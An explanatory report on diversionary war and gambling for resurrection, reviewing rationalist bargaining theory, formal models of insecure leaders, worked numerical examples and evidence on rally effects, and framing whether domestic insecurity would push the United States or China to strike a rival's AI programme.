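# Diversionary war and gambling for resurrection: do insecure leaders start conflicts, and would they strike a rival's AI effort?

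## What diversionary war and gambling for resurrection mean

Diversionary war is a conflict that a leader starts or escalates mainly to improve their political position at home. Gambling for resurrection is when a leader who would otherwise lose office takes a risky action with poor average prospects because success might save them. Researchers who study the causes of war use both ideas to explain wars that look like a bad choice for the country that starts them.

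### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth that the two sides could have kept. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of taking it by force, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each can expect 40 from a war, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that the central question for any theory of war is why governments that know beforehand that fighting is destructive fail to agree on such a division. One government's expectation of profit from the war doesn't explain this, because a settlement could have given it the same profit without the fighting.

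Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why states that act like a single rational person would fight rather than settle. One is that governments have reasons to exaggerate their strength and resolve to get a better deal, so neither side can be sure which terms the other would accept. The other is that the two sides can see a deal they would both prefer to war, but cannot trust each other to keep it.

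Another answer is that the leader who orders a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon leaves this possibility out of his analysis, although he calls such mechanisms "very important empirically" in a footnote. Diversionary theory starts from this conflict of interest. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, describes the theory as a powerful alternative to explanations that treat the state as one actor.

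In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli use "political bias" to measure how far a leader's incentives for war differ from the country's. It is the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. When the ratio is one, the leader weighs a war as the country would. Two such leaders can always find a payment that avoids war, provided they can commit to peace once one of them has paid. When the ratio is above one, a war can attract the leader even if the country can expect a net loss, and if the bias is strong enough, no payment from the other side will prevent war. The leader's extra gain can be money, personal power or a better chance of re-election.

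The ratio can also fall below one. A leader who expects voters to punish a defeat will count the losses from war more heavily than the country does, and will be more cautious than the country would like. Whether insecurity makes a leader warlike therefore depends on how a war and its possible results would change that leader's chance of staying in office.

### Two ways a war can help a leader

Diversion works through public support. The usual channel is the rally effect, a short-lived rise in a leader's approval at the start of an international crisis or war. Glaeser (2006), in *The Political Economy of Warfare*, describes another channel that doesn't require a surge in patriotism. In this model, voters know how good the current leader is at running a war but know nothing about the challenger's ability. This hardly matters in peacetime, but during a war it makes changing leaders risky, so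 a skilled war leader gains votes. The leaders most tempted to fight are therefore those who are good at war and otherwise unpopular. An incumbent who expects to win the election anyway has little reason to take on the burden of governing a country at war.

A leader who wants support wants it soon and without heavy losses. A visible confrontation with a weak opponent would achieve this, and a crisis that never leads to fighting might too.

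In gambling for resurrection, a leader who is about to lose office anyway may gamble on war because they have little more to lose if it goes badly, while the country bears the rest of the damage. The gamble can make sense even if the public never rallies behind the war, as long as a victory would change its mind about the leader.

The term "gambling for resurrection" first described wars already under way. In Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), citizens know much less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they judge leaders by the result and remove those who fail. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it means citizens will sometimes remove a leader who made the best choice available and was unlucky. It also leads a leader who is losing a war to keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop, because the leader knows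 that stopping now means removal. Other writers have since extended the idea to leaders who start wars to avoid being removed.

Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that leaders can have reason to take risks in war even when citizens are well informed. They assume only that leaders want to keep their jobs and that their supporters respond to how the conflict turns out. A leader who would lose the job under the likely outcome prefers a plan that could end much better or much worse to a certain disappointment. The same leader would play safe if the likely outcome were good enough to keep the job. Their example is Germany in early 1917, whose leaders launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the First World War.

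Goemans and Fey call their model one of diversionary war, and many writers use the two labels loosely. The distinction matters because the two motives should leave different evidence. If leaders use conflict as a diversion, disputes should become more common when support is slipping but recoverable, and many of those disputes should be small. If leaders gamble for resurrection, those close to removal should take large risks and prolong wars. A president with weak approval ratings three years before an election has a motive to divert but hardly any to gamble.

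### Preventive strikes and mixed motives

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The motive is a coming shift in power, and it would exist even if the attacking country's leader were perfectly secure. In Fearon's analysis, the rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak and would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this, so it may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same problem behind both preventive wars and preemptive attacks. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes first because it fears that the other side is about to.

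A leader's personal interest can also work against a preventive strike. In a second version of Glaeser's model, the rival country poses a real future threat, and leaders may be too peaceful for their country's good. They bear some of the war's burden now but may have left office by the time much of the benefit arrives. By the same reasoning, a leader who expects to lose office within a year has even less reason to attack over a threat that is ten years away, unless the attack would help them stay in power.

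An attack can have several motives. Levy, in *Domestic Politics and War*, suggests that leaders who face both military decline and division at home may be especially willing to gamble on a war that might solve both problems. The historian Fritz Fischer and others have argued that this combination led Germany to bring on war in 1914. Levy adds that internal conflict can itself cause national decline, in which case both motives have the same cause.

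So the useful test of diversion is whether the leader would have fought if secure at home. If not, domestic politics made the difference, even if the leader also had other reasons to fight. A war the leader would have fought anyway is not diversionary, even if it made the leader more popular. Nobody can run this test directly, so researchers compare secure and insecure leaders in similar situations, or read what leaders and their advisers said to each other in private. Showing that a leader was in trouble when the war began is not enough, since most leaders are in some kind of trouble most of the time.

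Some wars that few people would call diversionary also meet the test. Levy quotes the historian Ernest May's judgment that President William McKinley took the United States into the Spanish-American War of 1898 for "a cause in which he did not believe", under domestic political pressure. A more secure McKinley might have kept the peace. But the demand for war was itself his domestic problem, so he was not using the war to distract the public from something else.

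### From Simmel to Levy

The idea is much older than the research on it. Shakespeare's Henry IV advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". The modern theory began with the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in the early twentieth century that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and centralized. He wrote that an outside war is "sometimes the last chance for a state ridden with inner antagonisms" to overcome them. Otherwise, he thought, such a state might break up for good.

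In 1956 the sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions. The group must already have a minimum of unity, and its members must see the threat as aimed at all of them, not just one faction. If either condition fails, an outside conflict will deepen the group's divisions. Levy points out that political scientists constantly cited Coser but often forgot these conditions.

More recent work has found a rational basis for the effect. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) models rival groups whose members divide their resources between producing wealth, fighting the other group and fighting each other. The members choose enough outside conflict to keep the peace within their own group, even though nobody is hiding anything or making a mistake.

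The evidence was weaker than the theory's popularity suggested. Levy's essay describes two largely separate literatures. Historians had written confident accounts of leaders who went to war to solve problems at home, including the French in 1792, the Russians in 1904 and the Argentine junta that seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Richard Rosecrance's comparative study of Europe from 1740 to 1960 linked war to the insecurity of ruling elites. Yet when political scientists correlated measures of internal and external conflict across many countries, they generally found no relationship, or a weak one once they took account of the type of government. Levy critiqued the hypothesis at greater length in *The Diversionary Theory of War* (1989).

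Levy tentatively thought the link was more substantial than the statistics of the time implied, and did not conclude that the historians were wrong. Most of the statistical studies used data only from 1955 to 1960, a short and unusually peaceful period. They also could not establish the direction of causation. Trouble at home may lead a government to attack, but it may also tempt a neighbour to attack while the country is weak, and wars themselves cause unrest when governments raise taxes to pay for them. If Coser was right, moderate trouble should encourage war and severe trouble should discourage it, so a study that combines the two could find no link even if both effects were strong. Better data and methods did not settle the matter, and in 2010 Fravel still described the results of two decades of further statistical tests as mixed and often contradictory.

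### Counting disputes and measuring trouble

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Full-scale wars are rare, so to get more cases, most statistical studies use militarized interstate disputes, which are recorded cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, up to and including war. A finding that troubled leaders start more disputes may therefore be mostly about threats and troop movements. The records also concentrate on open acts by governments, so they may miss covert sabotage or cyberattacks.

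Trouble at home is harder to measure. Figures for economic growth, inflation and unemployment exist for many countries and years, but a recession that would drive one leader from office may barely threaten another. Approval ratings are closer to what an elected leader worries about, but they are of little use where people cannot safely answer a pollster. Counts of protests, strikes and riots cover more countries, though the counts may be low in a very repressive state because people are afraid to protest.

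The most direct measure of a leader's insecurity is the risk of removal. Jonathan Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) uses Levy's broad definition of diversion as the use of force for domestic political purposes. It argues that the audience depends on who can remove the leader. An elected leader has to impress the public, while an autocrat has to worry about officers and colleagues. By one count that Powell cites, more than two-thirds of authoritarian regimes end in a coup, so he looks at coup risk instead of elections or the economy. Coup risk is still an estimate, because the standard measure he discusses relies on background conditions, such as past coups, and does not show whether plotters have an opportunity to act.

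A threat to one leader's job is also different from regime insecurity, which is a threat to the survival of the ruling system, such as a rebellion or a crisis of legitimacy. A ruling party can replace a failed leader and stay in power, and a leader with no rivals can head a system that is losing control. Some scholars expect regime insecurity to lead to compromise abroad rather than conflict, because governments under internal threat want to free resources for use at home. This claim is known as diversionary peace.

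Strategic avoidance is the tendency of other states to avoid disputes with a leader who has a domestic reason to fight, for instance by postponing a provocation or settling a quarrel early. Powell notes an argument by Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins that this is easier to do with democracies, because outsiders can see their politics. If they are right, a president in trouble at home may start few disputes because foreign governments give them few opportunities, and researchers using statistical data could mistake this for a lack of motive.

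### The question for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. A strike on an AI effort is a physical attack, cyberattack or sabotage meant to delay or destroy a rival state's advanced AI development.

If the government of the United States or China believed that the other was about to gain a lasting advantage from AGI, it would have a motive for a preventive strike regardless of who its leader was or how popular that leader was. The question is whether trouble at home would make either country's leader more or less likely to strike the other's AI effort.

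## Formal models of why an insecure leader would fight

A formal model specifies what each person wants, knows and can do, and uses mathematics to work out what they would choose. Models of diversionary war show which conditions the argument needs, including some that are easy to miss when the argument is made only in words. They cannot measure how often leaders fight for domestic reasons.

### Judging leaders by results

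In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens judge their leader by results because they know less about a war's prospects than the leader does. They also cannot tell whether the leader is adventurous or timid. They want to keep an adventurous leader from starting foolish wars and a timid one from avoiding wars worth fighting.

Removing leaders whose wars fail can restrain those inclined to start risky wars. A leader tempted by a war with a 30% chance of success would then face a 70% chance of losing office, which may be enough to prevent the war.

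A leader's interests can conflict with the citizens' when a war is already going badly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that stopping now would leave the country 20 worse off than before the war. Fighting on for another year has a 10% chance of recovering the whole loss and a 90% chance of doubling it to 40. On average, fighting on leaves the country 36 worse off, so citizens who knew the odds would stop. But the leader is certain to lose office by stopping and has a 10% chance of keeping it by fighting on, and a bigger defeat is no worse for the leader than a smaller one because either means losing office.

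Citizens could try to solve this by promising to spare any leader who ends a losing war. But that promise would make starting a war safer for leaders, since they could give up if it went badly. So citizens may have good reason to keep removing leaders who fail, even though this prolongs some wars.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, model how citizens should punish leaders when they can do so for settling as well as for going to war. They find that citizens do best if they always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether citizens should punish backing down more harshly than going to war depends on the status quo and the cost of war. Even citizens who choose the best rule can therefore make it hard for a leader to back down.

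### War as a test of ability

A leader who is still at peace can be in a similar position if a recession or a scandal has made removal likely. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, argue that a leader cannot lose more time in office through war than they could have expected in peace. A leader who expects to last only another month therefore risks only that month by fighting, and a victory might bring years. But this assumes that a victory would win over people who wanted the leader gone because of a recession, and it isn't obvious why it would.

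One reason an insecure leader might fight is that war gives people information about the leader's competence. *Good Times, Bad Times, and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Richards, Morgan and colleagues, 1993) assumes that leaders know how competent they are but the public doesn't. The public estimates a leader's competence from results at home and abroad, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

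Suppose the public thinks a leader is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent leader would win a difficult military operation 80% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. After a victory, the public should think there is a 67% chance that the leader is competent, and after a defeat, a 25% chance. The public should expect victory 60% of the time, so the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 50%, the same as its estimate before the operation.

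War therefore makes the leader's reputation likely to end up much better or much worse, without improving it on average. If the public keeps any leader it thinks at least 60% likely to be competent, the leader in this example will lose office at peace but could keep it by winning a war. A leader already at 65% would keep office at peace, and so would be foolish to take the same risk.

The result also depends on how hard the operation is. If a competent leader would win 95% of the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time, victory raises the public's estimate that the leader is competent only from 50% to about 51%. Beating a weak opponent is safe but does little to show competence. The leader would gain much more if the public believed the easy operation had been difficult. Richards and colleagues conclude that leaders can often improve their chances only by changing how difficult the public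 thinks an operation is. They also distinguish the rally effect from the public's long-term judgment of competence. Approval could jump on the first day of an operation that later convinces the public the leader is incompetent.

*War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides 1995) shows that a leader can gain from war even if voters are rational and know as much as the leader does. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, also titled *War Politics* (2004), explains that voters in the model care about two abilities, managing the economy and fighting wars. In peacetime they can see the president's economic record but have no evidence of the president's ability in war, so they assume it is about the same as the challenger's. If the economy has done well, the president is ahead and wins, but if it has done badly, the president is behind and needs voters to learn something new.

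Fighting a war shows voters how good the president is at it. Suppose a president is two points behind the challenger on the economy, and is equally likely to be three points better or worse than the challenger at war. The president is certain to lose the election without a war, but has an even chance of winning with one. Voters may understand why the president started the war and still prefer a president who turned out to be good at it. A president who was two points ahead would avoid war, because it could only reduce the chance of winning.

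In Glaeser's model, voters already know how good the incumbent is at war, so only skilled war leaders gain from fighting. In Hess and Orphanides's model, by contrast, any unpopular president who can stand again has a motive to fight, even one with no particular talent for war. They report that the United States started conflicts more often after a recession began in a president's first term than at other times, which fits their model.

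Hess and Orphanides extended the argument in two 2001 papers. *War and Democracy* finds that the motive would still cause some wars even if every country were a representative democracy and nobody could profit by seizing another country's wealth. *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* adds leaders who care partly about the public's welfare and can choose how large a conflict to have. Recessions still make conflict more frequent in this version, but the conflicts may stay small, and American data from the Cold War were consistent with that. This is in tension with the point about easy victories, because a conflict small enough to spare the country may also be too small to impress anyone.

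Haynes (2017) argues in *Diversionary conflict* that the rally and gambling theories also predict different types of target. A leader who wants a rally can fight an enemy the public already fears or dislikes, while one who wants to prove their competence needs an opponent who is hard to beat. Haynes notes that nobody had tested the two theories against each other.

In Alastair Smith's 1996 model of democracies, leaders are most tempted to fight when foreign policy could decide the election. A leader who is sure to be re-elected doesn't need a war. Being in danger of losing office isn't enough to create the motive either, because a war can't help a leader whom voters would reject even after a military victory.

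Most of these models are about elections, but Liporace models a rally that could also protect a government from revolt. Citizens who dislike their government may put off rebelling during a war because a revolt would weaken the country against its enemy. The government then benefits from being at war, whether or not it is winning, and might have little interest in ending it quickly.

### A worked example

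The basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Say that keeping office is worth 1 to a leader and losing it is worth 0. If the leader stays at peace, the chance of keeping office is q. If the leader goes to war, the chance of winning is 0.3. The leader keeps office with probability 0.8 after a victory and 0.1 after a defeat, and the war costs the leader 0.05 either way. The value of war to the leader is then:

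(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) − 0.05 = 0.26

A secure leader with q = 0.7 stays at peace, while an insecure leader with q = 0.2 fights even though the war will probably end in defeat. If the country would gain 10 from victory and lose 10 from defeat, it would lose 4 on average by fighting. That affects the decision only if it changes the leader's own losses or chances of keeping office.

With everything else the same, the insecure leader would fight if the chance of victory were above about 21%, while the secure leader would need a chance of about 93%.

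So far the worst outcome for the leader is losing office, but some leaders also face prison, exile or death. Suppose this penalty is 0.5 and applies only to a leader who loses office after a defeat. The chance of losing the war and then losing office is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so the penalty lowers the value of war by 0.315, to −0.055. The insecure leader now stays at peace, and would do so even if the penalty were only 0.1.

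Now suppose the penalty applies however the leader loses office. The insecure leader has a 0.8 chance of losing office at peace, so peace is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The chance of losing office after a war is 0.69, so war is worth 0.26 − 0.345 = −0.085. War is the better option, so the leader fights.

| When the penalty of 0.5 applies | Value of war | Value of peace to the secure leader | Value of peace to the insecure leader | Who fights |
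|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Insecure leader |
| Only on losing office after a defeat | −0.055 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Neither |
| On any loss of office | −0.085 | 0.55 | −0.20 | Insecure leader |

The prospect of a terrible fate can make a leader more cautious if staying at peace would avoid it, or more reckless if it would not. A president who can retire comfortably after losing an election, but would face disgrace or prosecution after a disastrous war, has a strong reason to accept the election result. A dictator whose successor would kill them whether or not they went to war has much less to lose by fighting. Finding out which situation is more common requires data on what happens to leaders.

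Debs and Goemans build a related model of bargaining between leaders in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. A leader will give up more for peace if the result of the dispute has little effect on their hold on office and losing office is not very punishing. They report that the theory successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic government get into wars, and offer it as an explanation of the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other.

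The example also depends heavily on how much a victory helps. If voters are so angry about the economy that winning would raise the insecure leader's chance of keeping office only to 0.3, war is worth 0.11 and the leader stays at peace. Timing matters too, since a victory can't save the job of a leader who has already lost office.

### What the rival can do

In the worked example, the other country only waits for the attack. A rival that understood the insecure leader's position could instead offer a settlement. The leader will accept any peaceful outcome that raises their chance of keeping office from 0.2 to more than 0.26, and a modest diplomatic success might be enough. The rival may lose less by granting one than by fighting a war.

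In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, each state could expect 40 from a war, so both would accept a settlement that gave each of them between 40 and 60. Suppose an insecure leader would also personally gain 15 from fighting. That leader will insist on at least 55. The rival can still offer up to 60, so a deal is possible, but only if it gives the insecure leader more than half. If the personal gain is 25, the leader will insist on at least 65, and no deal is possible. In general, no deal is possible once the leader's personal gain exceeds the two sides' combined loss from fighting, which is 20 here.

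Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* points out that including leaders in the calculation can also widen the range of peaceful settlements. If war would make the leader personally worse off by an extra 15, the leader would accept as little as 25, and any division between 25 and 60 would avoid war.

Ahmer Tarar, a political scientist at the Bush School of Government & Public Service, has worked on combining diversionary theory with this bargaining approach. Goemans and Fey, who take the combination further, class Tarar's 2006 model with earlier ones in which war results from missing information. In their own model, war can happen even though everyone has all the relevant information.

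Goemans and Fey begin with the selectorate, the people whose support a leader needs. Suppose there are 200 of them, and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of whatever is in dispute. The leader needs a majority. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who gets 40% of the stakes has about an 8% chance of keeping office, and one who gets 60% has about a 92% chance. The chance changes very quickly around the halfway point and hardly at all near the extremes.

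This is enough to make leaders take risks, even if they don't like risk for its own sake. A leader heading for a 40% share could choose a strategy that is equally likely to end with 20% or 60%. The average is still 40%, but the leader's chance of keeping office rises from 8% to about 46%. A leader heading for 60% would be unwise to gamble between 40% and 80%, because the chance of keeping office would drop from 92% to about 54%.

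Goemans and Fey then let two such leaders bargain. Suppose a safe leader makes an offer to a leader in danger, who can accept it or turn it down and gamble. The outcome depends on how much of the stakes each leader needs to keep a majority. If one needs half and the other needs 40%, some division will keep both in office, and the safe leader makes a concession. If the leader in danger needs two-thirds, no division can save both. The safe leader would have to give up their own job to save the other's, and prefers to face the gamble.

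When the leader in danger makes the offer and the rival is safe, the model always ends in a gamble. This is partly because the rules of the game allow the safe leader to respond to an offer but not to make one. In a real crisis, that leader could volunteer a concession. Goemans and Fey also leave out the costs of war, but they argue that adding some cost would not change the basic result, since a leader who gambles in their model strictly prefers to do so.

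Voters in this model would be better off if they could promise not to punish leaders who started from a weak position. But nobody would believe the promise, because voters have no reason to keep a leader after a bad outcome.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Britain and Germany in the winter of 1916–17. By then German leaders doubted they could win by ordinary military means and believed a poor settlement would bring down the monarchy. They refused to share power with the working class, so they needed land and money from the war to repay the public for its sacrifices. British leaders could make political concessions instead, and in 1918 Parliament more than doubled the number of people who could vote.

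So the German leaders needed much more from a settlement than the British leaders did. In December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". British leaders knew that Germany would find this unacceptable and that submarines were a danger. But they were confident of eventual victory, so they chose to risk a submarine campaign rather than offer terms that would have prevented it. On 9 January 1917 the German leadership decided to launch the campaign.

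The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey claim only to show the mechanism at work in one important war. The leaders in this case also took a bigger risk after more than two years of war, whereas a leader at peace usually has more alternatives.

### Strategic avoidance and the problem of testing

Rivals can also try to avoid disputes with an insecure leader. Chiozza and Goemans reason that a leader who would benefit personally from a conflict can demand better terms, because the threat to fight is more believable. Other countries would then gain less from a dispute with this leader and run a higher risk that it ends in war. Chiozza and Goemans credit Smith's 1996 paper as the first to consider how one leader's domestic troubles affect what foreign leaders do.

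A strong motive for diversion can therefore have almost no visible effect on the statistics. Suppose secure leaders face 20 confrontations and turn a quarter of them into armed disputes. Over the same period, insecure leaders turn half of theirs into disputes, but they face only 10 because other countries are careful around them. Each group has five disputes. A researcher who counted disputes would find no relationship between insecurity and conflict, even though insecurity had doubled leaders' willingness to fight. Concessions would have a similar effect, since a dispute that a rival settles before anyone threatens force doesn't appear in the data.

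*Scapegoating Strategically* (Gent 2009) offers another reason for inconsistent results. In its model, one state may attack and the other tries to deter it. Each leader wants to stay in office, and neither side has full information about the other. War becomes more common if the attacking leader has a motive to divert, but not necessarily if the defending leader has one. A worsening economy could also make war more likely over one range of economic conditions and less likely over another. Studies of different periods or countries could then reach opposite conclusions without any of them being wrong.

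These arguments make the theory difficult to refute. Frequent fighting by insecure leaders supports it, but if they seldom fight, a defender can say that their rivals stayed away or gave in. Strategic avoidance can therefore easily become an excuse for weak evidence.

A rival can decline to provoke an insecure leader, but this doesn't stop the leader from starting a quarrel. Avoidance can explain a complete absence of diversionary wars only if leaders need a suitable provocation, or if rivals also make enough concessions to satisfy them. The rival must also see that the leader is in trouble and care more about avoiding a fight than about whatever is in dispute.

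The argument also has testable implications. If rivals avoid insecure leaders, those leaders should be the targets of fewer disputes and get better terms in negotiations. Conflict should also help them stay in office, since otherwise they would have no special reason to fight and rivals would have no special reason to avoid them. Chiozza and Goemans found fewer disputes aimed at insecure leaders, but no sign that the risk of becoming a target helped leaders keep their jobs. That is a problem for their explanation, which depends on conflict helping insecure leaders stay in office.

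Even the prediction about targets is disputed. Arena and Bak (2015), in *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, use mechanism design, which finds results that hold under many bargaining procedures. They conclude that leaders with a motive to divert should, if anything, be the targets of more disputes, although only under restrictive conditions. Their monthly data on the United States and its rivals from 1956 to 1996 gave suggestive support to this conclusion and none to strategic avoidance or the traditional diversionary theory. Because respectable models make opposite predictions, a test means little unless the researcher says beforehand which version of the theory it tests.

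## Whether using force raises a leader's support

A leader who uses force to win support needs the public to respond reliably enough to justify the risk. Most of the research is about the United States, where pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades.

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller defined a rally event as one that is international, involves the United States and especially the president directly, and is "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". Military interventions met this definition, but so did summit meetings with Soviet leaders and the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Mueller saw rallies as short interruptions in a president's general decline in popularity. A long war made that decline steeper.

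### Famous rallies and forgotten ones

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Jimmy Carter's approval rating rose 23 points to 61%. A year later it had fallen back to its earlier level, and Carter lost the election. George H. W. Bush's rating rose from 59% in January 1991 to 89% in February, during the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. It had fallen to 61% by October, and Bush lost the next year's election. The largest jump in Gallup's *History Shows Attack on Americans in Libya Could Spur Rally Effect* is 35 points, for George W. Bush after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

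Two of these three rallies followed attacks on Americans. Those two rallies show how the public may respond when an enemy strikes first, which a leader looking for a diversion cannot arrange. Even the Gulf War was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait five months earlier.

Being attacked doesn't guarantee a large rally either. Ronald Reagan's support rose only 4 points after American Marines were killed in Beirut in 1983. In Britain, people polled just after the Manchester bombing of May 2017 supported the prime minister, Theresa May, less than people polled just before it.

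Memorable rallies are also a biased sample, because people tend to forget crises that did not raise the president's approval. Gerald Ford's approval rose by 11 points when Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, but Lyndon Johnson's fell after North Korea captured an American ship and its crew in 1968.

Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, finds that only three conflicts from the Second World War onwards clearly raised a president's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) by 10 points or more: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq War (17). Net approval exaggerates how many people changed their minds, because someone who moves from disapproval to approval counts twice.

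### The average rally

*The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017) describes how estimates of the rally shrank as researchers chose their cases more carefully. Early studies typically put the rally at 5 to 7 points, but they concentrated on well-known events. Later studies used independently compiled lists, which included crises that few people remember.

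Lian and Oneal looked at all major American deployments of force between 1950 and 1984 that stopped short of combat. The average change in the president's approval was zero. Even well-publicized deployments during a crisis added only 2 or 3 points.

Oneal and Bryan then studied all 41 American foreign policy crises that a standard international database lists between 1950 and 1985. The average rally was 1.4 points. With other conditions held equal, the rally was more than 8 points larger when the president's main response was in the headlines of the *New York Times* than when it did not reach the front page.

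Baker and Oneal's *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (2001) covered all 193 militarized interstate disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992. The average rally was again minor, and they could not distinguish it from chance. Disputes that came during a crisis, when the country was not already at war, raised the president's support by about 3.5 points. Baker and Oneal concluded that a president could expect to gain no more than 5 points even in the best circumstances. Full-scale wars consistently brought large rallies, but they made up only 2% of the cases, about four disputes.

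They also found that rallies were larger when the United States had both started the dispute and was trying to change the status quo, a more encouraging result for a leader who wants a diversion. This is hard to reconcile with other research in Murray's review, which finds that presidents gain more from force when they present it as defensive or as a way to restrain an aggressor.

The large rallies lasted for months. John F. Kennedy gained 13 points from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and had lost them by the following June. George W. Bush's rating was still 68% in November 2002, compared with 51% just before the September 11 attacks. But a long war can eventually reduce a government's support. In ten countries between 1990 and 2014, governing parties benefited during at least the first year of a military intervention in which their country's troops suffered casualties, but voters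 began to punish them after about four and a half years.

A gain of 3.5 points could win a president a close election held a few weeks later, but it would do little for one who was ten points behind or whose election was two years away.

### Comparing people interviewed before and after

These averages mostly come from comparing a poll before the event with one after it, which could mislead in either direction. If presidents use force mainly when they expect the public to approve, the average exaggerates what they would gain at other times. If they use it when their approval is already falling, a real gain could look like no change.

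*Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) reduces this problem by using surveys that happened to be under way when a dispute began. People interviewed shortly before the dispute began should be similar to those interviewed shortly after, because nobody chose the interview dates with the dispute in mind. If the two groups rate their leader differently, the dispute is the likely cause.

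Seo and Horiuchi analysed 34,118 responses covering 46 militarized interstate disputes and the leaders of 27 countries. On average, the disputes reduced support for the leader, although the loss was smaller in some circumstances.

This is strong evidence against an automatic rally. It is weaker evidence about major wars, because most militarized disputes are threats or limited clashes. Interviews close to the start of a dispute also cannot measure what a leader might gain from winning it. That gain matters more to a leader who is gambling for resurrection than to one who wants a quick rally.

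### Why people rally

One explanation for rallies is patriotism. In an emergency, people think of themselves first as members of the nation, and the president represents the nation. If this is right, a rally should improve opinions of more than just the president. That happened during the Gulf War, when Americans also became more favourable towards Congress, more trusting of government and more positive about the economy. Patriotism can also explain why most rallies are small. Coser's condition for unity was that people see a threat to the whole nation, and few people see a minor clash on the other side of the world that way.

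The other explanation is that the president's critics go quiet. At the start of a crisis, the president has most of the information, and opposition politicians may think it unwise to criticize him. They say nothing or offer vague support. Reporters in Washington then have little disagreement to report, so the public hears unusually favourable news about the president. If the opposition keeps criticizing, there may be no rally, and the president's approval may even fall. Baker and Oneal's results fit this account because rallies were more likely when the White House made statements about the crisis and both parties supported the president's policy.

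Murray argues that both explanations are partly right. After a shocking attack, public anger can make opposition leaders afraid to criticize. As the threat recedes, people start thinking as Democrats or Republicans again, opposition politicians resume their attacks, and the rally fades.

Both explanations imply that rallies should be smaller in a polarized country. Patriotic feeling has to overcome stronger party loyalties, and opposition politicians have less reason to stay quiet when their voters dislike the president and want them to resist.

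A large rally would also require many opposition voters to change their minds. Suppose that 45% of voters belong to the president's party and 90% of them approve of the president. Another 45% belong to the opposition, of whom 5% approve, and the remaining 10% are independents. If a crisis raised approval to 95% in the president's own party and by ten points among independents, overall approval would rise by only 3.25 points. For overall approval to rise by ten points with those same gains, approval among opposition voters would have to rise from 5% to 20%.

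Evidence on whether opposition voters rally is mixed. Some American data suggest that independents and opposition voters account for most of a rally, which makes sense because fewer of them already support the leader. But monthly approval data from 1953 to 1994 suggest that opposition voters generally don't rally. *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier 2026) reports a poll on the 2026 war with Iran in which 90% of Democrats disapproved of the military campaign and 73% of Republicans supported it.

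### Do foreign threats reduce partisanship?

If foreign threats unite politicians, Democrats and Republicans should talk about a hostile country in more similar ways during a crisis with it. One measure of this is how accurately a computer can guess a politician's party from the words of a speech. In congressional speeches from 1873 to 2017, the parties did not consistently sound more alike during crises. They sounded more alike during some crises before 1940, but recent crises may have pushed them slightly further apart.

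Among ordinary voters, the effect is small and brief. In polls from 1953 to 2012, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president narrowed during security crises, but half of this effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. Election years affected the gap two to four times as much as security crises did.

In June 2019, 2,500 American adults took part in an experiment about the threat from China. Some read a warning attributed to nonpartisan experts, some read the same warning attributed to the Trump administration, and a control group read no warning. The expert warning reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how threatening they found China to about a third of its size in the control group. The administration's warning doubled the gap, because only Republicans became more worried.

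A similar experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, found less division between the parties. Some participants read a warning from the Biden administration, and others read one from the Trump administration or from experts. All three warnings increased support for tougher policies towards China, by similar amounts in both parties. Most Democrats and Republicans already agreed by then that China was a threat, which may be why the source of the warning mattered less.

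Neither experiment significantly reduced how much Democrats and Republicans disliked each other. So voters in both parties may come to favour a tougher policy without liking each other any more. The experiments did not test whether carrying out that policy would make a president more popular.

### Suspicion of the leader's motives

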